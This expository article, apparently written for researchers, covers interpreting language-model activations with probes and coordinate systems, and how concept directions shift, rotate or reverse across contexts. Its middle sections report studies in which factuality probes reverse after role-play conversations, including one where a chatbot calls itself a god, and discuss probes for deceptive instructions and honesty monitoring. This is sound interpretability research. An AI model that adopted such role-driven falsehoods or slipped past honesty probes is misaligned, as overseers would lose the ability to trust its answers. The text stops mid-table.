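# Choosing coordinate systems for interpreting neural network representations that vary with context

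## What a coordinate system for activations is, and what context can change

A neural network processes an input by computing lists of numbers, one layer after another. An *activation* is the list at one layer for one position in the input (in a language model, a word or a piece of a word). In a large language model, an activation has thousands of numbers, and no designer decided what any of them should stand for. Interpretability researchers try to find out what they stand for, and most of their methods need a *coordinate system*, a rule that turns an activation into numbers that a person can assign meanings to, such as "this number is high when the statement is true".

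The simplest rule of this kind is a *fixed axis*, which means choosing one direction in activation space, measuring how far each activation lies along it, and reading the result the same way for every input. But an activation also depends on *context*, meaning everything in the input before or around the item of interest. An axis that ranks items correctly in one context may rank them backwards in another, or give them all the same value. Anyone who relies on the axis then has to work out what changed and decide what to read instead, or show that the change is too small to matter.

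### Activations and the tools for reading them

Almost all current language models are transformers. For each position in the text, a transformer maintains a running activation, the *residual stream*. Attention blocks bring in information from other positions, feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time, and every block adds its output to the stream. A final step converts the stream into probabilities for the next word. Because context enters through the attention blocks, the activation at the word "bank" partway through the network can include contributions from an earlier "river" or "loan".

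An activation with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, and a *direction* is an arrow in that space. A *concept direction* is the direction along which activations differ most usefully when a concept is present rather than absent. Researchers estimate it from examples. The crudest method, which often works well, is to subtract the average activation of texts that lack the concept from the average activation of texts that have it.

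A *linear probe* predicts a property from an activation h by computing w·h + b. It multiplies each number in h by a weight from w, sums the products and adds an offset b. The researcher fits w and b to labelled examples. *Steering* adds a vector to a network's activations during a run to change its output. *Activation patching* replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another, so the researcher can see how the output changes.

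A successful probe shows that information can be extracted from an activation, but the network may not use that information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026, preprint) distinguishes representation formation, where the information is present, from representation use, and stresses that probing alone cannot establish use. A researcher also has to intervene on the activation and see whether the output changes as predicted.

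### The hypothesis that concepts are directions

Fixed axes are popular because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. The best-known early evidence is from 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that in word embeddings (one vector per word), "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". A single direction seemed to represent gender. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread much later. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used it by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

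The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" covers several claims. The strong version is that every concept a network uses is a direction. A counterexample is that some language models place the days of the week around a circle. The weak version is that some concepts are directions, which is nearly impossible to refute because a defender can dismiss any failed case as not one of those concepts. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, a peer-reviewed conference paper, separate three further meanings: the differences between matched pairs such as "king" and "queen" all point the same way, a linear probe can measure the concept, or adding a vector changes the concept in the output without changing unrelated concepts. They prove links between the three, but only for the last layer, where the output probabilities depend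 on the activation in a simple way.

Lee and colleagues propose a testable version. It fixes a network, a place in the network, a concept, and a distribution of inputs D. The concept counts as linearly represented there if some linear map predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance over inputs drawn from D. Because D is part of the claim, a direction that passes for one collection of texts has been shown to work only for that collection. In an early example of this problem, GloVe word embeddings reportedly solved 75% of analogy questions on earlier tests but fewer than 30% on a larger benchmark called BATS.

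Two facts can undermine how we interpret a direction, and the phrase "arbitrary coordinates" tends to blur them. The first is freedom of basis, which means that many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function with different internal activations. The second is variation with context, which means that even in a single trained network with fixed weights, where a concept is represented can change with the input.

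### One function, many sets of coordinates

Suppose that a layer produces an activation h and the next operation multiplies it by a weight matrix W. For any invertible matrix D, meaning one whose effect another matrix D⁻¹ can undo, we can replace h with h′ = Dh and W with W′ = WD⁻¹. Then W′h′ = WD⁻¹Dh = Wh, so everything downstream stays the same and the network behaves as before, even though its activation has changed.

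Angles between activations do change. Researchers often judge how alike two activations u and v are by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. Measured after the map D, it is

cos_G(u, v) = uᵀGv / (√(uᵀGu) · √(vᵀGv)), where G = DᵀD.

The matrix G is a *metric*, a rule for computing lengths and angles. Ordinary cosine similarity uses the identity matrix as G. For example, u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) are at right angles and have cosine 0. Multiplying them by the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) gives (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine is about 0.71. If the next weights undo this multiplication, the network's output stays the same, so it can't be used to determine which cosine is the "real" similarity.

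Cain (2026), in the single-author preprint *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tried this on small trained networks. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average. In a small image classifier, the average change was 0.05. In both networks, an activation's ten nearest neighbours before and after the map had a Jaccard overlap of 0.72. Cain describes the digits result as a change in roughly 28% of neighbours. That figure is too high, because Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across the two lists combined, so 0.72 means that about eight of the ten neighbours stayed the same. The effect grows with the distortion. When the map stretched one direction twenty times as much as another, about 37% of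 the activations had a different nearest neighbour.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026), also a preprint, points out that probes and steering vectors transform differently under such a map. A steering vector v is a displacement between activations, so it becomes Dv. A probe's weights w must become (D⁻¹)ᵀw to keep its predictions the same. If the steering vector and the probe's weights are both (1, 0) in the example above, the map leaves the steering vector at (1, 0) but changes the weights to (1, −1). Because the two are different kinds of object, comparing them by cosine, as researchers routinely do, assumes a metric.

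A real transformer has less of this freedom than "any invertible matrix" suggests. Most recent models normalise the residual stream with an operation called RMSNorm, which essentially divides an activation by its length. A rotation preserves length, so one can rotate before or after the division and get the same result, which is not true of a stretch. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that one can rotate the whole residual stream of such a network, adjust the weights to match, and get identical outputs. *ARO* (2026) notes that the embeddings, every layer and the output step must share the same rotation, because all blocks add to one stream. The older LayerNorm operation also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language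 Models* (2026), this removes the freedom to rotate unless the network is first rewritten in RMSNorm form, as Ashkboos and colleagues do.

Rotations don't change cosines, so this exact freedom gives no reason to distrust cosines in the residual stream. There is a reason inside an attention head, where more than rotations are allowed. The head compares a "query" vector from one position with a "key" vector from another, and only their dot product matters. Applying any invertible matrix to the queries and the compensating matrix to the keys leaves every dot product unchanged. Many models encode word order by rotating queries and keys, which limits the choice of matrix, but Yao and colleagues show that the remaining choices still allow enough stretching to alter cosines between keys. For example, the KeyDiff method saves memory by discarding stored keys that have high cosine similarity to others,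 and two sets of weights that compute the same function could lead it to discard different words. Yao and colleagues dispute the geometric explanation for why KeyDiff works, but not that it works.

Park and colleagues raise a similar doubt based on the training objective. That objective depends on the last layer only through the output probabilities. Applying an invertible map to the word vectors and the compensating map to the context vectors leaves those probabilities unchanged, so training does not determine which metric is correct. They therefore choose a metric in which concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the gender of the person it refers to, are at right angles, and they estimate it from the covariance of the word vectors. This requirement still leaves d free parameters to be set by convention.

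One can go further and allow every smooth, reversible change of coordinates at every layer, including curved ones, and then assign meaning only to properties that no such change alters. Near any given point, the only such property of the map from one layer to the next is its rank, the number of independent quantities that get through. If a layer with 512 numbers passes on only a 22-number summary, that fact holds in all coordinates. Over the space as a whole, topology is also preserved, for example whether the inputs that lead to one output form a line or a loop. These facts are solid, but they are of limited use for interpretability. Sparsity, on which many methods rely, is no longer informative, because a suitable choice of coordinates can make any layer look sparse. The data, the architecture or training must therefore restrict the choice of coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023)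 report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that training does in practice favour some coordinates of the residual stream.

One objection is that training returns one set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about the network people actually run. Yao and colleagues agree, but reply that the fact is about one trained network, and that anyone who wants to claim more must show that it recurs across training runs. This restriction matters little to someone monitoring a single deployed model, because the basis is fixed within one layer of one model. Freedom of basis is mainly a problem when comparing different networks, or different places inside a network.

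### What a reader wants from an axis

Suppose someone labels an axis "how factual the statement is". The label is a *name*, and it should apply to the same concept each time. The reader will also want a *sign*, so that a higher reading means more factual. A *unit* would make a step from 1 to 2 the same size as a step from 3 to 4. A *zero* would mark a point with its own meaning, such as the absence of the concept. The reader also nearly always assumes *comparability*, which means that a reading of 3 represents the same thing in every context.

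Few axes provide all of this. Psychologists faced the same problem long before anyone tried to interpret neural networks. A British committee spent seven years considering whether sensations such as loudness can be measured, and its members still disagreed at the end. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) answered that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by how the numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

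| Scale | Harmless change of the numbers | What one can still state | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | these two are the same, or different | numbers of football players |
| Ordinal | any increasing function | this has more than that | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | these two gaps are equal | Celsius and Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | this is twice that | length, weight |

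Each row permits fewer changes than the row above it and supports more statements. Twenty degrees Celsius is not "twice as warm" as ten, because the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Similarly, we can't conclude that a statement with a probe score of 4 is twice as factual as one with a score of 2, because the offset b depends on the examples used for fitting, which makes the zero largely a convention.

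The same test works in many dimensions, and Yao and colleagues apply it to the quantities that interpretability researchers report. Every invertible linear map preserves the dimension of a subspace and whether one subspace contains another. Only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling preserve angles and nearest neighbours (and a shift changes the angles between activations themselves unless one subtracts the mean first). Even uniform rescaling changes lengths, distances and the strength of a steering vector. So when a paper estimates a direction, compares it with another by cosine and then reports how strongly to steer, each step needs stricter assumptions than the last, and the paper's conclusion depends on the strictest.

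Statisticians have never agreed on how strictly to follow these rules. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) uses inches and centimetres to restate the principle. Both units are legitimate, so one should use only statistics that do not depend on the choice between them. *Measurement Theory*, a published letter, responds to an email debate among statisticians in the early 1990s over how far such rules should control an analysis. Stevens himself granted that psychologists often got fruitful results from averages that their ordinal scales did not strictly support. The dispute matters less for interpreting activations, because we can ask whether a conclusion would still hold after a change that is known to happen without forbidding any calculation.

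### When the context moves the concept

All of Stevens's changes apply to every reading at once, as when someone converts a whole table from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Context causes a worse problem, as if some rows were in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit, with no column showing which. Each row is a valid measurement, but comparisons across rows are meaningless.

This can happen even when the network's weights never change. The weights determine the function from inputs to activations, and the surrounding text is part of the input, so the same item can have different activations in different texts.

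One example is a network trained on records of the board game Othello. According to the survey by Lee and colleagues, linear probes trained to tell black stones from white ones were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. The network represented ownership, and which colour counts as "mine" depends on the moves played so far. Because the players normally alternate, black switches ends of the mine–yours direction with nearly every move. A researcher who tried only a black–white axis might have concluded that the network did not represent colour linearly.

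A constructed example makes the possibilities easier to compare. Four items have sizes s = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each activation has three coordinates, of which the third stays at 0 throughout. The same four items appear in three contexts:

| Size s | Context A: (s, 0, 0) | Context B: (10, s, 0) | Context C: (−s, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (10, 1, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 0, 0) | (10, 2, 0) | (−2, 0, 0) |
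| 3 | (3, 0, 0) | (10, 3, 0) | (−3, 0, 0) |
| 4 | (4, 0, 0) | (10, 4, 0) | (−4, 0, 0) |

A researcher who has seen only context A will take the first coordinate as the axis for size. This is correct in A, where the readings are 1, 2, 3 and 4, with the right sign, unit and zero. In context B, the first coordinate is 10 for every item, and the sizes are in the second coordinate instead. In context C, the readings on the first coordinate are −1, −2, −3 and −4, so the largest item gets the lowest score. If the researcher had used A to set a threshold of 2.5 for "large", all four items would count as large in B and none would in C.

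On Stevens's scheme, the failure in B is more severe than the one in C. The readings in C are a one-to-one relabelling of those in A, so the items can still be told apart, but every statement about which has more or less is false. The readings in B do not even keep the items distinct. C is also easier to correct if the reader knows which context applies, because flipping the sign recovers the readings in A, including their unit and zero. In B, flipping or rescaling the first coordinate does not help, and the reader has to look along a different direction.

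Changing the basis does not produce a linear reading that rises with size in both contexts. Any linear reading of these activations has the form w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + b. In context A this equals w₁s + b, which rises with size only if w₁ is positive. In context C it equals −w₁s + b, which rises with size only if w₁ is negative. An invertible linear map of the whole space, followed by a linear reading, is just another linear reading with different weights, so the same contradiction applies. This covers rotating the activations, rescaling them to equal variance in all directions, and adopting the metric of Park and colleagues. Each applies the same transformation to both contexts, which preserves the difference in sign between them.

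## Testing whether a direction keeps its meaning in a new context

In the constructed example, applying the axis from context A to the items in B and C exposed both failures. The same test works on a real network, where nobody knows the coordinates in advance. The researcher fits a probe in one set of contexts, freezes it, and uses it to score the same items in other contexts.

### Running the test with a frozen probe

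Before fitting anything, the researcher has to decide which readings ought to change with context. "Sound can travel through a vacuum" is false whatever comes before it, but an earlier sentence about children playing in water is evidence for "The children are wet." In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) applied truth probes to statements of the second kind, presented alone, after a relevant premise, after its negation, after an unrelated premise, and after a premise whose content they had replaced with random characters. The unrelated and scrambled premises served as controls, since they should leave the reading unchanged. In Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the probes responded to relevant premises, but irrelevant ones often changed the readings too. Without the controls, the effect of irrelevant premises would have been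 mistaken for sensible updating.

Once the labels are settled, the test has five steps:

1. Split the items into a training set and a held-out set, and put every item into every context with the same wording and answer format.
2. Fit the probe on the training items in the original contexts. Then freeze the weights, the offset, the layer, the position in the text, and any mean or scale used to normalise the activations. Re-centring the activations separately in each context amounts to refitting the offset.
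3. Score the held-out items in the original contexts. If the probe does badly here, there is no meaning to lose.
4. Score the same held-out items in each new context and report each context separately.
5. Fit a second probe on the training items in the new context. If it succeeds where the frozen probe fails, the information is still in the activations, but the first probe no longer finds it.

Reporting accuracy separately for each context matters because an average can hide a reversal. A probe that is right 95% of the time in nine contexts and 5% of the time in a tenth averages 86%, which looks like a slight loss of accuracy.

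A common score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfectly reversed ranking. The AUROC depends only on the order of the items, so anyone who will use a threshold should also report the accuracy at the frozen threshold.

The last step matters in *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene in a group conversation. A probe trained on three-line reconstructions of the scenarios performed near chance on complete conversations, but repeating the whole analysis on complete conversations gave broadly the same pattern of results.

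However, refitting a probe in each context can't replace testing a frozen one. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements honestly or deceptively and trained a separate probe for each instruction. The probes could predict the model's "True" or "False" answers under every instruction. Long and colleagues conclude that a single boundary serves all the prompts, but separately fitted probes would predict the answers just as well if the boundary had reversed between prompts.

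The labels need the same care, because they can reverse even when the representation does not. In the preprint *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained honesty probes on Llama 3.3 70B. In one dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements were labelled as lies because they went against what the user asked for. A probe trained on that dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. Because of the labels, a probe that tracked plain truth in both settings would also score below 0.5. The result therefore suggests, if anything, that part of the truth direction survived the instruction, rather than that the direction partially reversed.

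### "Factuality" over the course of a conversation

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, a January 2026 Google DeepMind preprint by Lampinen, Li and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence that a direction can reverse. Most of the experiments use Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight chat model. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became correct, which prevents a probe from succeeding by learning that "yes" is usually right. They filtered the results by hand. Generic questions covered basic science and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Other questions concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

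They presented each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as the model's answer and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer word. This gave a reading for both answers, including ones the model would not have chosen. A logistic regression trained on 90% of the generic questions then gave each answer a score φ = w·h + b, which is higher for factual answers. The summary measure is a *margin*:

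margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question qᵢ and aᵢ⁻ is the non-factual one. The margin is positive when factual answers score higher overall and negative when they score lower.

The offset b cancels in each difference, so the margin equals the sum of w·(hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) and can't detect a context that shifts all scores by the same amount. Suppose a factual answer scores 2, a non-factual one scores −2, and a long conversation lowers both by 5. The margin is still 4, but a monitor that flags every score below zero now flags both answers. Lampinen and colleagues also plotted the two kinds of answer separately, and found that in one conversation all answers drifted somewhat towards "non-factual", in addition to the reversal. Because the margin is a sum, a few questions with large differences can also outweigh many with small ones.

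Lampinen and colleagues first tested a short exchange in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two demonstrations follow, including one in which the model claims that the Earth is bigger than the sun. The gap between factual and non-factual answers shrank after the announcement and reversed after the demonstrations. An "ethics" direction also reversed. They suspected that the probe had picked up whichever answer the model treats as appropriate, which is normally the true one. For the later experiments, they added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set, so that the probe had to find a direction that still separated factual from non-factual answers under this prompt.

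That direction still reversed in two longer conversations. In one, a user and a chatbot discuss whether the chatbot is conscious. In the other, the chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Lampinen and colleagues replayed both from scripts, as though Gemma had produced the chatbot's replies. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative.

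Gemma's behaviour changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage of questions that Gemma itself answered correctly, not the accuracy of the probe:

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
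| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

Since the readings and the answers moved together, the axis may track the answer that fits the role the model is playing. Lampinen and colleagues favour this explanation, and several variations support it. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the readings alternated with the speaker. When the researchers extended the chakra conversation with a turn in which the model criticises its earlier replies, the margin on chakra questions partly recovered but did not rise above zero. Stories changed the readings much less than the conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed them, and a story about a language model gaining consciousness changed them somewhat more.

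Gemma hadn't written its side of the script, but this made little difference. When Lampinen and colleagues let Gemma generate its own replies in the consciousness conversation, using nearly the same user messages, the readings reversed in much the same way.

The evidence from other models is more limited. Gemma 3 12B showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4B model changed little, possibly because it uses context less. Qwen3 14B, from a different developer, showed the same reversal on opposite day. Lampinen and colleagues could not use Qwen for the conversations because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly in an empty context, so there was no baseline for measuring change. They also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that finds a direction without labels by requiring consistent readings for a question's two possible answers. After a conversation, it often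 did worse than chance even on generic facts.

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few conversations and few concepts, and have no mechanism to explain the change. Because they took the readings after the answer, they could not easily check whether the representation affects what the model says. In a separate experiment that steered activations before the answer, the effect reversed in the chakra conversation but not in the consciousness one. Asking the question might itself change the role the model is playing. A negative margin also does not show whether the axis or the items moved.

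Some probes keep working in long conversations. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested whether probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models could still distinguish conversations in which the model had opposite instructions about its state. On turns 2 to 10, the separation had the right sign in all 32 combinations of model and concept and was statistically significant in 31. The probe for interest became less sensitive, with its average separation falling from 3.2 standard deviations at the first turn to 2.4 afterward. Neither these results nor Gemma's chakra conversation can establish whether a different probe will keep working.

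### How far apart two fits of the same direction can be

Many studies fit one direction per context and compute the cosine between them, instead of freezing a probe. A cosine below 1 does not by itself show that the direction changed, because two fits within a single context also disagree when each uses a limited set of examples.

For a difference of means, we can estimate the size of this disagreement. Let d be the true difference between the two averages. An estimate from N examples adds random noise to it, and *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that the total variance of this noise falls in proportion to 1/N as one adds random comparison examples. In thousands of dimensions, the noise vectors from two independent estimates are nearly at right angles to each other and to d. They therefore lengthen the estimates but add almost nothing to the dot product, which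 gives

cos(d̂₁, d̂₂) ≈ ‖d‖² / (‖d‖² + τ²/N),

where τ² is the noise variance at N = 1. The result is the most agreement one can expect between two contexts when nothing has changed.

In the preprint *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured how closely two estimates of the same concept's direction agree at the same layer. Henry split about 250 sentence pairs per concept into two halves, estimated the direction from each half, and compared the estimates. Across seven models, the average cosine ranged from 0.966 to 0.975, with a mean of 0.970. An eighth model, Gemma 2 2B, reached only 0.760, so 0.97 can't be assumed for other networks. An August revision of the preprint withdrew several of its claims.

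The cosine between two estimates of the same direction also depends on the amount of data. If 125 pairs give 0.97, the formula predicts about 0.84 for 20 pairs and 0.56 for five. A researcher with five pairs per context could therefore find an angle of 56 degrees between two contexts even if the direction were the same in both.

Henry used the measurement to study how directions change between layers, not between contexts. The average cosine between a concept's directions at the start and end of the range of layers where it forms was 0.285, far below 0.97. Henry notes that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the 0.97 comes from the layer where the concept is clearest and estimates at the starting layer are probably noisier. Henry also takes the absolute value of every cosine, so a complete reversal counts as no change. A version of the method that compares contexts would need to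 keep the sign to detect reversals.

*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same check to two conditions, comparing the direction associated with a higher penalty for missed cases to the one associated with a higher penalty for false alarms. It estimates each direction twice, once on each half of the patients, to find what cosine to expect from noise alone.

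When one context is noisier than the other, we can correct for the noise. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the standard formula for correlations, in which the observed value equals the true value times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Under the assumptions above, the same formula holds for cosines, with each context's split-half cosine as its reliability. If these are 0.97 and 0.76, the expected cosine between the contexts is at most √(0.97 × 0.76) ≈ 0.86. An observed cosine of 0.80 then corresponds to a true cosine of about 0.93, so the direction has changed only slightly.

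The two fits should use different items. If the same questions appear in both contexts, their quirks affect both estimates in the same way, which raises the cosine and can hide a real change. Fitting the direction for context A on one half of the items and for context B on the other half avoids this. The resulting cosine should be compared with the cosine between fits on the two halves within each context.

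Directions estimated from published sample sizes can also be less reliable than they seem. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for most datasets, a direction estimated from 100 samples has a cosine above 0.9 to a reference direction estimated from 500. If the reference were exact, two independent estimates, each with a cosine of 0.9 to it, would have a cosine of only about 0.81 to each other.

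Noise can even produce an apparent trend. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fits one direction for agreement at each turn of a discussion among language models and finds that the directions become more similar as the discussion proceeds. The direction itself might be stabilizing, or the later estimates might be less noisy. Repeated fits within each turn would distinguish these explanations.

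### Why right angles are the default

In high dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular, so a cosine near zero does not by itself show that two contexts use separate representations, though it is often taken to. The cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions is a sum of d products, each of typical size 1/d and equally likely to be positive or negative. The products mostly cancel, so the sum has typical size √d × 1/d = 1/√d. With 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.022, and about 95% of random pairs are at an angle between 87.5 and 92.5 degrees. With 8,192 dimensions, it is 0.011.

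Golechha and colleagues used this fact to challenge a prominent result from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed conference paper. Park, Choe and colleagues report that hierarchies appear as right angles, so that the vector for "animal", for example, is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". These angles depend on the metric, which they estimate from the covariance of the word vectors. Using this metric is equivalent to *whitening* the word vectors, a linear transformation that gives them equal variance in every direction and removes the correlations between coordinates.

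In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a 2025 post for the ICLR blog track, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reran the published code on categories that should not produce right angles. Made-up categories of random objects still produced them, as did joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in roughly opposite directions. The right angles appeared even when the researchers replaced the trained word vectors with random ones.

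A longer version of *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* on the forum LessWrong explains why. If the space has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, whitening can make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular. The post's example has six such vectors of equal length, a to f, and the first three are "bleggs". If the vector for "blegg" is the average of a, b and c, and "lant" is a kind of blegg whose only member is a, then "blegg" is perpendicular to "lant" minus "blegg", as in the real hierarchy, although both words are made up. (The post uses the sum of the three vectors instead of the average, but then the dot product isn't zero.) The model, Gemma 2B, has 2,048 dimensions and a far larger vocabulary, so its word vectors are only approximately perpendicular, but this is close enough to account for most of the published plots.

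These right angles are no evidence of hierarchical structure in trained models, because they appear without it, though trained models may still have such structure. Comparing directions across contexts raises the same problem. A cosine near zero may mean that the concept has moved to an unrelated direction, or that both estimates are mostly noise. Split-half cosines within each context can distinguish the two. If they are 0.97, a cosine of 0.05 between contexts shows that the direction has changed. If they are only 0.1, the same 0.05 is almost no evidence about whether it changed.

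The opposite mistake is to call directions unrelated when they are far more similar than chance would predict. In the workshop paper *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes for correct answers on seven question sets and described cosines below 0.5 as near-orthogonal. Their activations have 3,584 dimensions, so the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.017, and a cosine of 0.5 is 30 standard deviations above zero. Two directions with that cosine are 60 degrees apart and have a good deal in common. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports much smaller cosines in a similar comparison, mostly below 0.17.

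Even those comparisons assume that directions are equally likely to point anywhere, which isn't true of real activations. In the data of Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, activations have 8,192 numbers but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions. In a space of 100 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a cosine of 0.17 would be unremarkable. A more realistic chance level comes from shuffling the labels within each context, refitting by the same method, and recording the resulting cosines.

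Low-variance directions can also make the cosine between two probes misleading, because the probes' weights along them affect the cosine but hardly affect the readings. For example, if the second coordinate is 0 for every item, probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) give identical readings, yet their cosine is −0.98. One remedy is the *Mahalanobis cosine*, which is cos_G from the previous section applied to the probes' weights, with the covariance matrix of the activations in the new context as G. It equals the correlation between the two probes' readings over those activations, which is 1 in the example. It also stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, as long as the probes and the covariance are transformed to match.

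Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte's preprint *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) tests how well the cosine similarity between two probes fitted on different datasets predicts the first probe's AUROC on the second dataset. In each of the eight conditions, which covered three models and 24 datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for at least 93% of the variation in AUROC, while the ordinary cosine accounted for as little as 6%. The Mahalanobis cosine accounted for less (79%) when the reference direction was a difference of means, and unbalanced classes weakened the relationship in simulations. Fitting the second probe requires labelled examples from the new context, and a researcher can use those labels to score the first probe directly, so the Mahalanobis cosine is more useful for explaining a failure than for detecting one.

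## Telling apart a shift, a rotation, a reversal and a change of shape

When a frozen probe fails in a new context and a refitted one succeeds, the information is still in the activations but arranged differently. If every activation has shifted by the same amount, subtracting the new average makes the old probe work again. If all the activations have rotated together, the probe's weights have to be rotated with them. If the distances between items have changed, neither correction restores the old outputs. A probe's score doesn't show which of these changes occurred, because it depends only on where activations fall along one direction.

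### A sequence of fits

A better test uses all the coordinates. The researcher records the same items in both contexts and tries to predict each item's new activation from its old one, starting with the simplest rule. Let x be an item's activation in the old context and y its activation in the new one, both written as rows of numbers, and let x̄ and ȳ be the averages over the training items. The fits are:

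1. Shift: ŷ = (x − x̄) + ȳ.
2. Shift and rescale: ŷ = c(x − x̄) + ȳ, with a single number c ≥ 0 for all coordinates.
3. Shift, rescale and rotate: ŷ = c(x − x̄)Q + ȳ, where Q is an *orthogonal* matrix, meaning one that preserves all lengths and angles. Mirror reflections count as well as rotations.
4. General linear map: ŷ = (x − x̄)M + ȳ, where M can also stretch some directions and flatten others.
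5. No map. If none of the above predicts new items better than ȳ does, the new context needs coordinates of its own.

The score is R² = 1 − Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖², summed over items not used in the fitting. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as always predicting ȳ, and negative for worse ones. The simplest fit that scores about as well as any more complex one identifies the kind of change.

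Finding Q is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Stack the centred activations x − x̄ into a matrix X and the centred activations y − ȳ into a matrix Y. We want the orthogonal Q that minimises ‖XQ − Y‖², the sum of the squared entries. Because Q preserves lengths,

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best Q makes tr(QᵀXᵀY) as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the coordinate axes, and another rotation or reflection. Here it gives XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with entries σ₁, σ₂, … ≥ 0. Then

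tr(QᵀXᵀY) = tr(ΣZ) = σ₁Z₁₁ + σ₂Z₂₂ + …, with Z = VᵀQᵀU.

Z is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the sum is largest when Z is the identity matrix. Therefore

Q = UVᵀ and c = (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) / ‖X‖².

In the four-item example, an item of size s has activation (s, 0, 0) in context A and (10, s, 0) in context B. The averages are (2.5, 0, 0) and (10, 2.5, 0). After centring, the items in A are at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on the first coordinate, and those in B have the same values on the second. The only non-zero entry of XᵀY is in row 1, column 2, and equals 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 5. So σ₁ = 5, the scale is c = 5/5 = 1, and Q must map (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0). One solution is the quarter turn with rows (0, 1, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The predicted activation in B is (s − 2.5)(0, 1, 0) + (10, 2.5, 0) = (10, s, 0), which matches the actual activation exactly.

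The table gives the total squared error of each fit from A to B and from A to context C, where the activations are (−s, 0, 0). Predicting the new average for every item gives an error of 5 in both cases.

| Fit | Error in B | Error in C |
|---|---|---|
| Old activations unchanged | 260 | 120 |
| Shift | 10 | 20 |
| Shift and rescale | 5 | 5 |
| Shift, rescale and rotate | 0 | 0 |

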